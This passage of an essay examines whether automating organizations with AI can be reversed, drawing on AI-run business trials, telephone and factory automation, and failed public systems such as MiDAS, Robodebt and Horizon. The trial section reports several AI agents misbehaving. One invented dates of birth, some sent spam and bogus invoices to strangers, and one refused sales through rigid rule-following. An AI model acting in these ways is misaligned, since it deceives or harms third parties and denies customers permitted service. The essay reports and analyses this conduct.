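Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses, started with vending machines in the offices of AI companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, while people restocked the machines and could help with orders for a fee. One AI-run machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away everything it had. But in June 2026 the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the business at Anthropic's office was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he didn't "actually think humans can do much better".

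An agent running an office vending machine has customers nearby who can tell it what they want. In December 2026 Andon Labs published a harder test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents had to think of a business and find their own customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and ten had sold nothing.

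In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, because it did very little. It bought few advertisements, made no sales, and applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, including energy reports for builders and programs for funerals, but spent so much on advertising that it lost $203 per business. Profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of business ability if an agent can come first without making a sale.

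The test had no human competitors, so it can't show that people would have done better. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and must have spent about $1,710. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on their advertisements bought something, and Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, still slightly less than the businesses spent. Many sensible businesses also lose money in their first three days. But the reported losses leave out the cost of running the AI models, so the real losses were larger.

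The agents were also less independent than "AI-run" suggests. Each business came with a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini twice made up a date of birth for sign-up forms, while Fable refused to give a false one. For now, a business still needs a person who can be held responsible, because banks and websites expect one.

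A trial by another company in August went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing from customers and had spent about $360, plus about $2,800 on the AI models. They also sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. Two agents that reached their email limits started sending strangers invoices, which the payment company would still deliver, for a total of $12,431. The researchers stopped one of these runs after people wrote in to complain, and voided all the invoices.

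Correcting course was easy there because the agents' victims complained to people who had no stake in the business and could shut it down at once, and no customer depended on the business. An insurer that received similar complaints would have to decide whether they were typical, and couldn't simply shut down its claims department.

Andon Labs has also put AI in charge of physical businesses. It signed the lease for a café in Stockholm, gave an agent called Mona the budget and had it run the café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café as a success after two weeks. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report by the news site SFGate that the company's San Francisco shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. The early rush at the café is weak evidence that AI can run a business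 well, since some people probably came because AI was running it.

### How much pressure there is now

Competitive pressure to use AI is strongest for separate pieces of work, and it has grown quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, though one more doubling would bring it close to 100%. A firm that refuses to use AI for such work may already be paying more than its rivals. That pushes firms to automate roles and, once AI does several neighboring pieces of work well, larger units.

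Firms have a strong reason to automate teams whose work a computer can check, which includes much of the work at AI companies. The case is weaker for other teams, but the coordination problems may not last. The second Fermat run was about nine times faster than the first, but that figure overstates the progress because the second run had many more agents and reused some of the earlier results. The improvement between models in the truce and group-decision experiments is better evidence, because the tasks stayed the same. *Worse Together* gives some support to Ofer's prediction that replacing people one for one will become uncompetitive, but only for agents without clear priorities or rules.

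The insurer has little reason yet to fear a rival run entirely by AI. It is hard to say how soon that will change, because Andon Labs has published only one round of its December test, and running a vending machine is too easy to show whether AI could run an insurance company. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average balance of about $15,500 over five runs. The next-best model averaged about $11,200. But a simulation has no real customers who can trick the agent or stop coming.

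AI might also become competitive at managing existing companies, which already have a product and customers, before it can start profitable ones. Skyfall AI, a startup, plans to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its AI handle pricing, marketing, customer support and finance, according to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026). Skyfall hopes to double the business's revenue in six months while gradually reducing people's involvement. The business would then have reached organization-level automation through a series of small steps.

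Trials of a few days can't show whether such a company could still change course. In Christiano's account, a proxy works for a time before it diverges from what people wanted, and 77 hours may not be long enough for the divergence to appear. A new business also has no experienced staff whose skills could fade and no board that has slowly stopped asking questions. Even the office vending machine, which has run for much longer, could close tomorrow with little harm to anyone. Skyfall's six months would test more, but if its AI did badly, many of the people who used to run the business would probably still remember how to run it.

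## Earlier waves of workplace automation

Economic history covers decades, so for each earlier wave of automation we can ask which unit the machines replaced (such as a role or a team), how long the change took, and when it became too late to reverse. Historians have mostly studied why firms adopted machines so slowly, not whether firms could have given them up, so we have to infer when it became too late.

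### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to replace its telephone operators with automatic switches. The company had plenty of money, made its own equipment, and had tested automatic switches since the early 1900s. Operators made up over half its workforce, so automation could save it a lot of money.

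The switch replaced a single task, plugging in wires to connect a caller, but almost everything else at AT&T depended on that task. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the bill and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. To do without operators, AT&T needed new telephones with dials, new directories, new ways of billing and handling emergencies, and sometimes new buildings. It had to teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices. In large cities, a number began with the name of an exchange, which callers said aloud to the operator, so AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial to let callers dial the name.

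The early machines weren't good enough either. In AT&T's first tests they saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. The company began recommending them for large cities only in 1917, when its engineers expected them to cut the number of operators needed by 70–80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why a firm in this position might not automate one piece at a time. The firm has several activities, such as billing and customer service, and each combines a task of its own with a task that they all share, such as connecting calls. The cost of an activity is

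1 − ½α × (how many of its two tasks are automated) − β (if both are done the same way).

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the value of having them match. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. An activity costs 0.85 if people do everything, 0.90 if the firm automates only the shared task, and 0.65 if it automates both. Automating only the shared task makes the firm worse off whenever β is more than half of α, so in that case the firm will do nothing until it can afford to change everything at once.

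The models of competition discussed earlier also predict that firms will automate several tasks at once, but in those models they do so because people then have fewer results to check. Feigenbaum and Gross have no measured values for α and β, so their model shows how the need for matching could have held AT&T back, but not how much of the delay it caused.

It can't explain most of the delay after 1919, when AT&T knew how to make the change. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute that part mainly to small towns, where automatic switching saved less. Each new subscriber can call all the others, so possible connections grow roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. In their model, the savings from automatic switching grow the same way, so a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some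 dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it may be a poor guide to industries where firms have to keep up with rivals. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to invest in equipment, because it could use the expense to justify higher prices. They also doubt that competition would have made it automate sooner, since each company would have had a smaller share of the market and less to gain. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took 64 and 79 years from the first automatic exchange to the last manual one. These comparisons make it less likely that AT&T was unusually slow, but all three systems had little competition, so they can't show how strong competition would have affected the speed of automation.

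### How long the telephone companies could have gone back

AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert each telephone exchange to dial, and similar towns could convert many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the change itself took a few minutes, in which workers cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the new machines.

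The switch to dial service was closer to team-level than to role-level automation, because in a small city machines took over nearly all the local operators' work at once. The company as a whole still automated gradually. If dial service had failed in Lawrence, Lowell could have kept its operators and lent some to Lawrence. An insurer with several offices could likewise automate one whole department at a time and keep the others as a reserve until it knew how the first had done.

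Loss of skill probably wouldn't have prevented phone companies from returning to human operators. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so companies were used to training replacements. They also kept some operators after the change, for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

Finding enough people would have been much harder. The network was growing so fast that, according to one account from 1930, AT&T would soon have needed most of the young women in American cities as operators. Once the machines were handling more calls than operators could have, going back would have meant giving up many of those calls, even if every former operator remembered how to do her job.

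Growth can therefore take an organization past the point of no return without any deskilling. The simple recovery model discussed earlier compares an organization's remaining human capacity with a fixed minimum, but that minimum rises as the work grows. If the work grows by 10% a year and human capacity stays the same, the share that people could take back falls by about 9% a year and halves in a little over seven years. For example, an insurer might double its customers because its agents settle claims so cheaply. Even if it kept all forty of its old claims handlers in practice, it might still be unable to do without the agents.

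### What happened to the operators

Similar cities converted to dial service at different times, which made it possible to measure the effects on workers. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) covers 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 got dial service before the 1940 census. It dates the conversions largely from local newspapers and compares each converted city, before and after the change, with cities of similar size that hadn't converted. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80% almost immediately after a city converted.

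Individual women are hard to follow through old censuses because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to link about 27,000 operators to their records in the next census. They then compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods. Operators in cities that converted were eight percentage points, or about a third, less likely to have the same job ten years later than if their city hadn't converted. Those over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working at all, and the women who still had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

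Young women who entered the labor market afterwards did much better. They were as likely to find work as earlier generations had been, and many became secretaries or worked in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Great Depression.

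The conversions therefore harmed the people who already had the skill, and later generations never learned it. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 59% of the telephone industry's operators in 1930 but only 28% in 1940. The companies still needed experienced operators for difficult calls but had far fewer jobs for beginners. Ide's model of how novices learn suggests that losing beginner jobs could eventually leave too few experts, though telephone companies had decades to adjust.

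Feigenbaum and Gross found that in the cities that converted, employment in the telephone industry fell by about 30%, while the small number of managers and quality-control staff rose slightly, so each manager had fewer people to supervise. In the insurer's automated claims department, by contrast, one manager might be responsible for more decisions than forty handlers used to make.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

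Factory electrification went from large units to small ones. Before electrification, as Devine describes in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a single steam engine or water wheel powered a nineteenth-century factory. It turned long iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to every machine. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and workers had to keep thousands of oilers filled and tighten the belts as they stretched.

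At first, factory owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Owners then began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and finally put a motor on each machine. The table shows how these changes altered the effect of a breakdown. The last column is an inference from Devine's descriptions of the equipment and buildings.

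| Source of power | When it was common | What one breakdown could stop | What a return to steam-driven shafts would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steam engine | Until about 1900 | A whole room or factory | Nothing |
| One large motor on the old shafts | 1880s and 1890s | A whole room or factory | Reconnecting or buying an engine |
| A motor for each group of machines | 1890s to 1920s | One group | Installing long shafts and often moving the machines |
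| A motor for each machine | From the 1920s | One machine | Installing shafts and belts throughout, and often a stronger building |

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. But adding motors to an old layout brought only small gains. A factory that switched to motors that each drove a group of machines typically used 20–25% less coal. Fuel for power was at most about 3% of the cost of its products, so the switch cut that cost by less than 1%.

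The large gains came when owners reorganized their factories. With a motor on each machine, they could place machines in the order the work passed through them, instead of in rows beside a shaft. They could also use the space under the ceiling for cranes and better lighting, and add a new wing without stopping production. According to a summary of manufacturers' reports from 1901, output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from engineers and companies enthusiastic about electricity, so a typical factory may have gained less.

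The economic historian Paul David made the long wait for these gains famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared it with the slow payoff from computers. He blamed the delay largely on old factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his explanation that owners couldn't profitably replace plants that still worked. Machine tool makers also had to redesign their products to fit electric motors, and many factories couldn't buy cheap power until electric utilities grew.

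Productivity then rose very quickly. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that US manufacturers' output grew less than 1% a year faster than their use of labor and capital for about three decades, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. They credit electricity with only part of this rise. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, real hourly wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers had more reason to keep good workers and use them well.

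Power originally came in large units because small steam engines wasted much more fuel than large ones. Electric motors removed that reason, and the units shrank. Better technology therefore doesn't always lead firms to use larger units. With AI, the size of the unit may depend on whether separate agents can learn to do as well together as a single agent that handles everything, which they often couldn't do in *Worse Together*.

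Electrification was easiest to reverse right after the motor replaced the engine, when the shafts were still in place. A shoe factory in Maine kept using its shafts until 1962. Once an owner had put up a lighter building that couldn't hold heavy shafts, going back would have meant rebuilding it. The point of no return came with the reorganization that made electricity worthwhile, which for many factories was years after they bought their first motor. Similarly, an insurer whose AI agents still fill in the old forms and pass them along in the old order can put a person back at any step. After it redesigns the process around the agents, those steps may no longer exist.

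Giving each machine its own motor didn't make factories more independent. The share of their motor capacity that ran on electricity bought from utilities rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. A broken motor then stopped only one machine, but a failure at the power company could stop many factories at once. Similarly, an insurer could replace its claims handlers with forty AI agents, each easy to switch off, and still depend entirely on the company whose model they all run on.

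### One occupation out of 270

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen traced what had happened by 2010 to the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census. Most still existed in some form. Some, such as boardinghouse keeper, had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, and a few because a different technology had made them obsolete, as the telephone did to telegraph operators. Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because machines took over its work.

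An occupation is made up of tasks, and machines usually take over only some of them. An elevator operator did little besides run the elevator, so once passengers could do that by pressing a button, almost none of the job remained. A telephone operator, besides connecting local calls, also handled long-distance calls and emergencies. When automating part of a service makes it cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the firm may then need more people for the remaining tasks.

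Bessen's count is good evidence against predictions that automating many of an occupation's tasks will soon abolish the occupation, but much weaker evidence about whether people could do without the machines. Telephone operators remained in the census even though dial service had eliminated most of the young operators' jobs in one city after another. The telephone industry still had about 153,000 operators in 1940, down from 182,000 in 1930, although machines by then served 60% of AT&T's telephones. A census would also keep counting the insurer's claims handlers if they only approved whatever the agents proposed.

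### Three people in the cockpit, then two

Regulators controlled how fast airlines replaced cockpit crew, one role at a time. In the 1950s a long-distance airliner might have had two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. The flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems, stayed longer.

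By the late 1970s manufacturers were designing airliners that could monitor their own systems, so that two pilots could manage them. The main US pilots' union wanted a third crew member on the new planes. President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute, and in July 1981 it concluded that two pilots could fly the planes safely and that safety didn't justify adding a third crew member. The decision covered new models, including the Boeing 757 and 767. Older airliners kept flying with flight engineers for decades, so airlines could compare the two arrangements and still had experienced engineers in case two-pilot crews worked badly.

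Regulators could also, in principle, have reversed that decision by ordering airlines to add a third person. But a cockpit designed for two has no flight engineer's panel, so that person would have had little to do until the manufacturer redesigned it. As in the factories, the workplace had been built around the automation, which made the automation much harder to undo than the decision to permit it.

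The current dispute is over whether one pilot is enough. Airbus and some airlines have explored letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and some companies hope eventually to have only one pilot on board. Supporters point to lower costs and increasingly capable automation, and argue that pilots could get better rest on long flights. Pilots' unions reply that a lone pilot could fall ill or make a mistake that nobody catches. A study for the European Union's aviation regulator concluded in 2025 that flying with one pilot during the cruise couldn't be shown to be as safe as flying with two in existing cockpits.

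Both sides have money at stake, since the unions are protecting jobs and the companies want to save on wages. But cutting the cockpit crew from two to one does differ from cutting it from three to two. After the flight engineer left, each pilot still had a colleague who could fly the plane and question a bad decision, which a lone pilot would not have. Counting how many people an organization replaces would miss this difference, because both steps remove one person.

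Regulators could keep their crew requirements partly because every manufacturer needs their approval before its planes can carry passengers. An airline therefore couldn't get ahead of its competitors by quietly removing a pilot. Plane crashes are also hard to hide, and investigators usually find out why they happened. A regulator that wanted to keep people in insurance claims departments would have neither advantage unless it approved automated systems in advance and checked a sample of the claims they refused.

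### Machines that didn't manage anyone

In all these cases, people still decided what the machines would do. A telephone switch couldn't choose the next city to automate, and an electric motor couldn't rearrange a factory. None of these waves automated a whole organization, and the machines couldn't have managed one, so the fact that people stayed in charge is weak evidence that they will stay in charge of AI.

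These cases are still worth learning from, mainly because much of the difficulty lay in organizations rather than machines. AI has to fit into the same kinds of organizations, with old software, contracts, habits and laws. Feigenbaum and Gross note that companies adopted AI relatively quickly for recommending products and detecting financial fraud, where it could take over a narrow task, and more slowly for discovering drugs, where many other steps would have to change. Their examples date from before AI agents became widespread, but the distinction remains useful.

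The history also shows that people can lose the ability to go back while they are fully in charge and satisfied with the results. The telephone network grew too large for operators to run by hand, and owners built factories that couldn't support the old drive shafts. Neither process required a machine that made decisions or resisted being switched off. If AI can do those things, they would be further causes of lock-in.

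The ninety years that AT&T needed are a poor basis for predicting how long AI will take, mainly because people had to do all the reorganizing. AT&T's staff spent decades improving equipment, changing telephone numbers and teaching customers to dial. AI agents can help write new billing software, test it and explain it to customers. Once an agent works, a firm can copy it far faster than AT&T could manufacture switches.

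A company may also need to make fewer changes to use an AI agent. The agent can read the emails, forms and manuals written for human staff, whereas a telephone switch couldn't handle a caller who asked for an exchange by name. In the model of AT&T, this would make β small, so it would be profitable to automate one role at a time. Later the company might redesign its forms and procedures for agents, as Clarke suggested. The value of matching would then become a reason to replace the remaining people, because each would need the work translated into a form a person can follow. An insurer could start with small, easily reversible steps and find that the last ones are profitable only if it takes them all together.

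The labor market's recovery from dial telephones may also be a misleading precedent for AI. Young women found other jobs because employers had plenty of work that no machine could do. If AI can learn new jobs as fast as employers create them, the next generation may not find an equivalent of the secretarial work that would-be operators took up. Institutions would then need people less, which would weaken people's influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

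Earlier automation was also easier to notice. A caller who got a wrong number knew it within seconds, but someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never find out that the refusal was a mistake. When a city changed to dial telephones, the telephone company had to hand out new telephones and directories, and local newspapers announced the date and often discussed what would become of the operators. An insurer can replace its claims department with AI agents without changing anything its customers see, so the public and the regulator may learn about it only if someone requires the insurer to tell them.

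## Case reports of automated systems that failed for years

Several public bodies have automated decisions about people's benefits or debts, made thousands of mistakes, and kept going for years. Lawsuits and public inquiries later reconstructed who knew what and when, so we can date these failures fairly precisely. Each delay has three parts, which match the parts of oversight. Noticing lasts from the start of the automation until the first clear warning, deciding lasts from then until the organization stops the automation, and recovering lasts until people are doing the work again and have repaired what damage they can.

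### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to process benefit claims and look for fraud. The state had been short of money since the 2008 financial crisis, and its auditor had found that the agency might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency also wanted to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The state did lay off many people, according to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, but neither Charette nor Kohl gives the number.

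MiDAS could take a fraud accusation from start to finish without anyone reviewing it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. When MiDAS detected a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. It recorded deliberate fraud against anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the person added that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then sent out notices, waited 30 days for an appeal, demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who hadn't answered her questionnaire, received a demand for $34,475, of which $7,095 was for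 benefits.

The agency's consultants, CSG, recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review them, but the agency left out the review. CSG also wanted to change the agency's culture, because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud when the penalties seemed too harsh. That reluctance had protected claimants, and automation removed that protection without anyone having to change the staff's minds.

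The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review by the state, which Michigan Public covered in *State review* (2016). Earlier that year, the state's Auditor General had similarly found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). That figure may overstate the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

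The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest count, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, including 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat.

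Having an investigator seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Investigators still got almost half of their cases wrong. The court found that staff used the same decision rules as the software, so involving a person added less judgment than one might expect.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of the reversals in an earlier batch of reviews were cases in which it had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits. Another 15% of the reversals resulted from information the agency obtained once it reached the claimant.

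### Fifteen months of warnings

Judges who heard appeals noticed the problem within seven months. On April 29, 2014, Judge Winston Wheaton threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The man had truthfully reported quitting his job, and the agency's representative agreed that he had committed no fraud. A Detroit Free Press investigation, which Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found more such rulings. MiDAS apparently couldn't read some records from the agency's old computer, or forms that people had faxed.

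Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear which director he warned. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, received updates on MiDAS at least every two weeks but testified that she knew of nothing worse than "a hiccup here or there", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

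The numbers she could see were good. Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and that penalties and recovered money increased the agency's funds from about $3 million to over $69 million in little more than a year. Such a rise looks like a great success if nobody checks whether the suspected fraud is real. This closely matches what Christiano expected of proxy goals, although here the proxy was bad from the first day.

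The teams that dealt with the results weren't in a position to question them. The head of the collection team testified that she had no power to stop collections. When people called her team to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The bankruptcy unit put together files for the state's lawyers without reviewing the documents in them. Similarly, an insurer could automate only its claims decisions and find that the people in its payment and legal departments don't think it is their job to ask whether a refusal was right.

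The agency switched off the automatic findings on August 7, 2015, fifteen months after Wheaton's ruling. If the system produced findings at a steady rate, about 23,500 of the findings the agency later reversed came after the ruling.

Accounts differ on why it stopped. Moffett-Massey said staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Kohl quotes MiDAS's vendor as saying the agency acted only once the story got enough newspaper coverage. Charette credits federal pressure and a lawsuit, but dates the decision to September. The US Department of Labor's written warning came on September 4, after the switch-off, and Moffett-Massey replied that the rules didn't forbid the practice. The staff's warnings and the newspaper coverage therefore seem to be better explanations. If the staff's warnings did make the difference, a fully automated department would have lacked the people who gave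 them.

Trained staff took over the fraud decisions immediately. The agency evidently hadn't lost the skill, probably because investigators had kept handling about a third of the cases. Repairing the damage took far longer. The agency needed two years to review the old cases and then refunded more than $20.8 million. Some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and a court didn't approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them until January 2024, as Carr reports. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the state was still taking money from the wages of some people who had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

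MiDAS stayed in use for other work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency expects the benefits part of the replacement system to be available later in 2026, according to its *MiUI Unemployment Update*.

### Robodebt

The Australian government made the same arithmetic mistake with a whole year's income. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it could divide the annual figure evenly across the year and demand repayment of the difference. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Previously, staff had often asked employers for pay records before deciding that someone owed money, but under Robodebt recipients had to find their own old payslips.

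Officials had doubts about robodebt before it began. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the department, was uneasy that the proposal was going forward without being tested on policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Her colleague Jason Ryman agreed but felt he had no time to hold it back, as Macdonald describes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023). Lawyers at another department advised that year that averaging didn't fit the law. The scheme went ahead anyway. Services Australia, the department's successor, dates the pilot to early 2015.

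The government then expanded the scheme quickly, and by Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016 but that the government persisted until November 2019. During that time, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected some debts based on averaging. The department didn't appeal those decisions, so it avoided a public ruling that would have applied to everyone. The department stopped only when a woman backed by legal aid lawyers took her case to the Federal Court and the government conceded that it had no valid basis for her debt.

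According to *Accountability and justice*, Robodebt raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts its cost to government agencies alone at A$971 million.

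The government repaid the money fairly quickly because it had records of whom it had charged, but it could do little about the other harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Establishing who was responsible took years. In March 2026, more than six years after the scheme stopped, Australia's anti-corruption commission published its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it (NACC, 2026).

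### Horizon

The British Post Office's failure lasted the longest of these cases, although it automated much less of anyone's job. From 1999, Horizon, a computer system made by the company now called Fujitsu, did the accounts for post office branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, still served customers and handled cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally made them pay it, but some shortfalls were software errors and no money was actually missing. More than 900 people were convicted of crimes in cases based on Horizon, many of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

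A subpostmaster who kept paper accounts could go back through them to look for a mistake, but couldn't do the same with Horizon's records, which only Fujitsu could fully see. English law also dropped a safeguard in 2000. Until then, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Afterwards, courts presumed that it had been unless the defendant could point to evidence otherwise, which was very hard for someone who couldn't inspect the system.

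Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, reported an unexplained shortfall soon after Horizon arrived there in 2000. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. An independent expert in a dispute over another branch concluded in 2004 that the computer equipment there was defective, and the Post Office settled. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Many subpostmasters said that the Post Office's helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. Each subpostmaster knew about only one branch, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare all the branches.

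The convictions continued until about 2015. Bates and more than 500 others brought a case, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in May 2024, a few months after a television drama about Bates made the scandal famous.

The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. It also found that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. The Post Office was still using a later version in 2025.

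### Two companies that went back to people

Public bodies rarely give up automation entirely, so we learn more about recovery from companies that have tried. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a Finnish accounting firm that stopped using a program that calculated how much value its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, lost each year. Accountants who were still responsible for the work found that they no longer properly understood how to do it, and they had to relearn it.

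While the software worked, there was hardly any sign of a problem, so nobody at the firm had dismissed a warning. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this "capability masking", where good output makes managers think they have replaced a skill when they still depend on people who have it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites the Finnish case as evidence that switching a system off doesn't bring back the abilities it displaced.

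This case fits the laboratory findings on skill loss, and it happened in ordinary office work without an emergency. But the firm had automated only one function, and its staff were still trained accountants who did related work every day. The firm was in a much better position to relearn than an insurer would be after dismissing its whole claims department.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is often cited as a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that Klarna would make sure customers could always speak to a person.

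The change was much smaller than many headlines suggested. Klarna began with a pilot of two people working remotely, and its AI assistant continued to handle about two-thirds of inquiries. By late 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents. The company added people for customers who wanted one and kept automating the rest. This was easy because outside contractors had supplied most of its human agents and still employed many of them. The case shows that a company can adjust its use of AI while trained people are available, but Klarna never tested whether it could do without the AI.

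### Where the time went

| System | What it automated | Noticing | Deciding | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Fraud findings, from the first flag to collection | 7 months (October 2013 to April 2014) | 15 months (to August 2015) | 2 years to review cases (August 2017); over 8 years to the damages settlement (January 2024) |
| Robodebt | Calculating and demanding debts | None (officials had doubts in 2014, before the pilot) | About 5 years (2014 to November 2019) | 1 year to the main settlement (November 2020) |
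| Horizon | Branch accounts | About 1 year (1999 to 2000) | About 15 years to the end of convictions (2015); 19 to the High Court ruling (December 2019) | Over 4 years from the ruling to the law overturning convictions (May 2024); compensation unfinished in 2025 |
| Finnish accounting firm | Fixed-asset calculations | Only after the software had gone | No decision to correct anything | Staff relearned the work |
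| Klarna | Most customer service chats | Within 15 months (February 2024 to May 2025), including deciding | Included in the previous figure | A pilot that began with two people |

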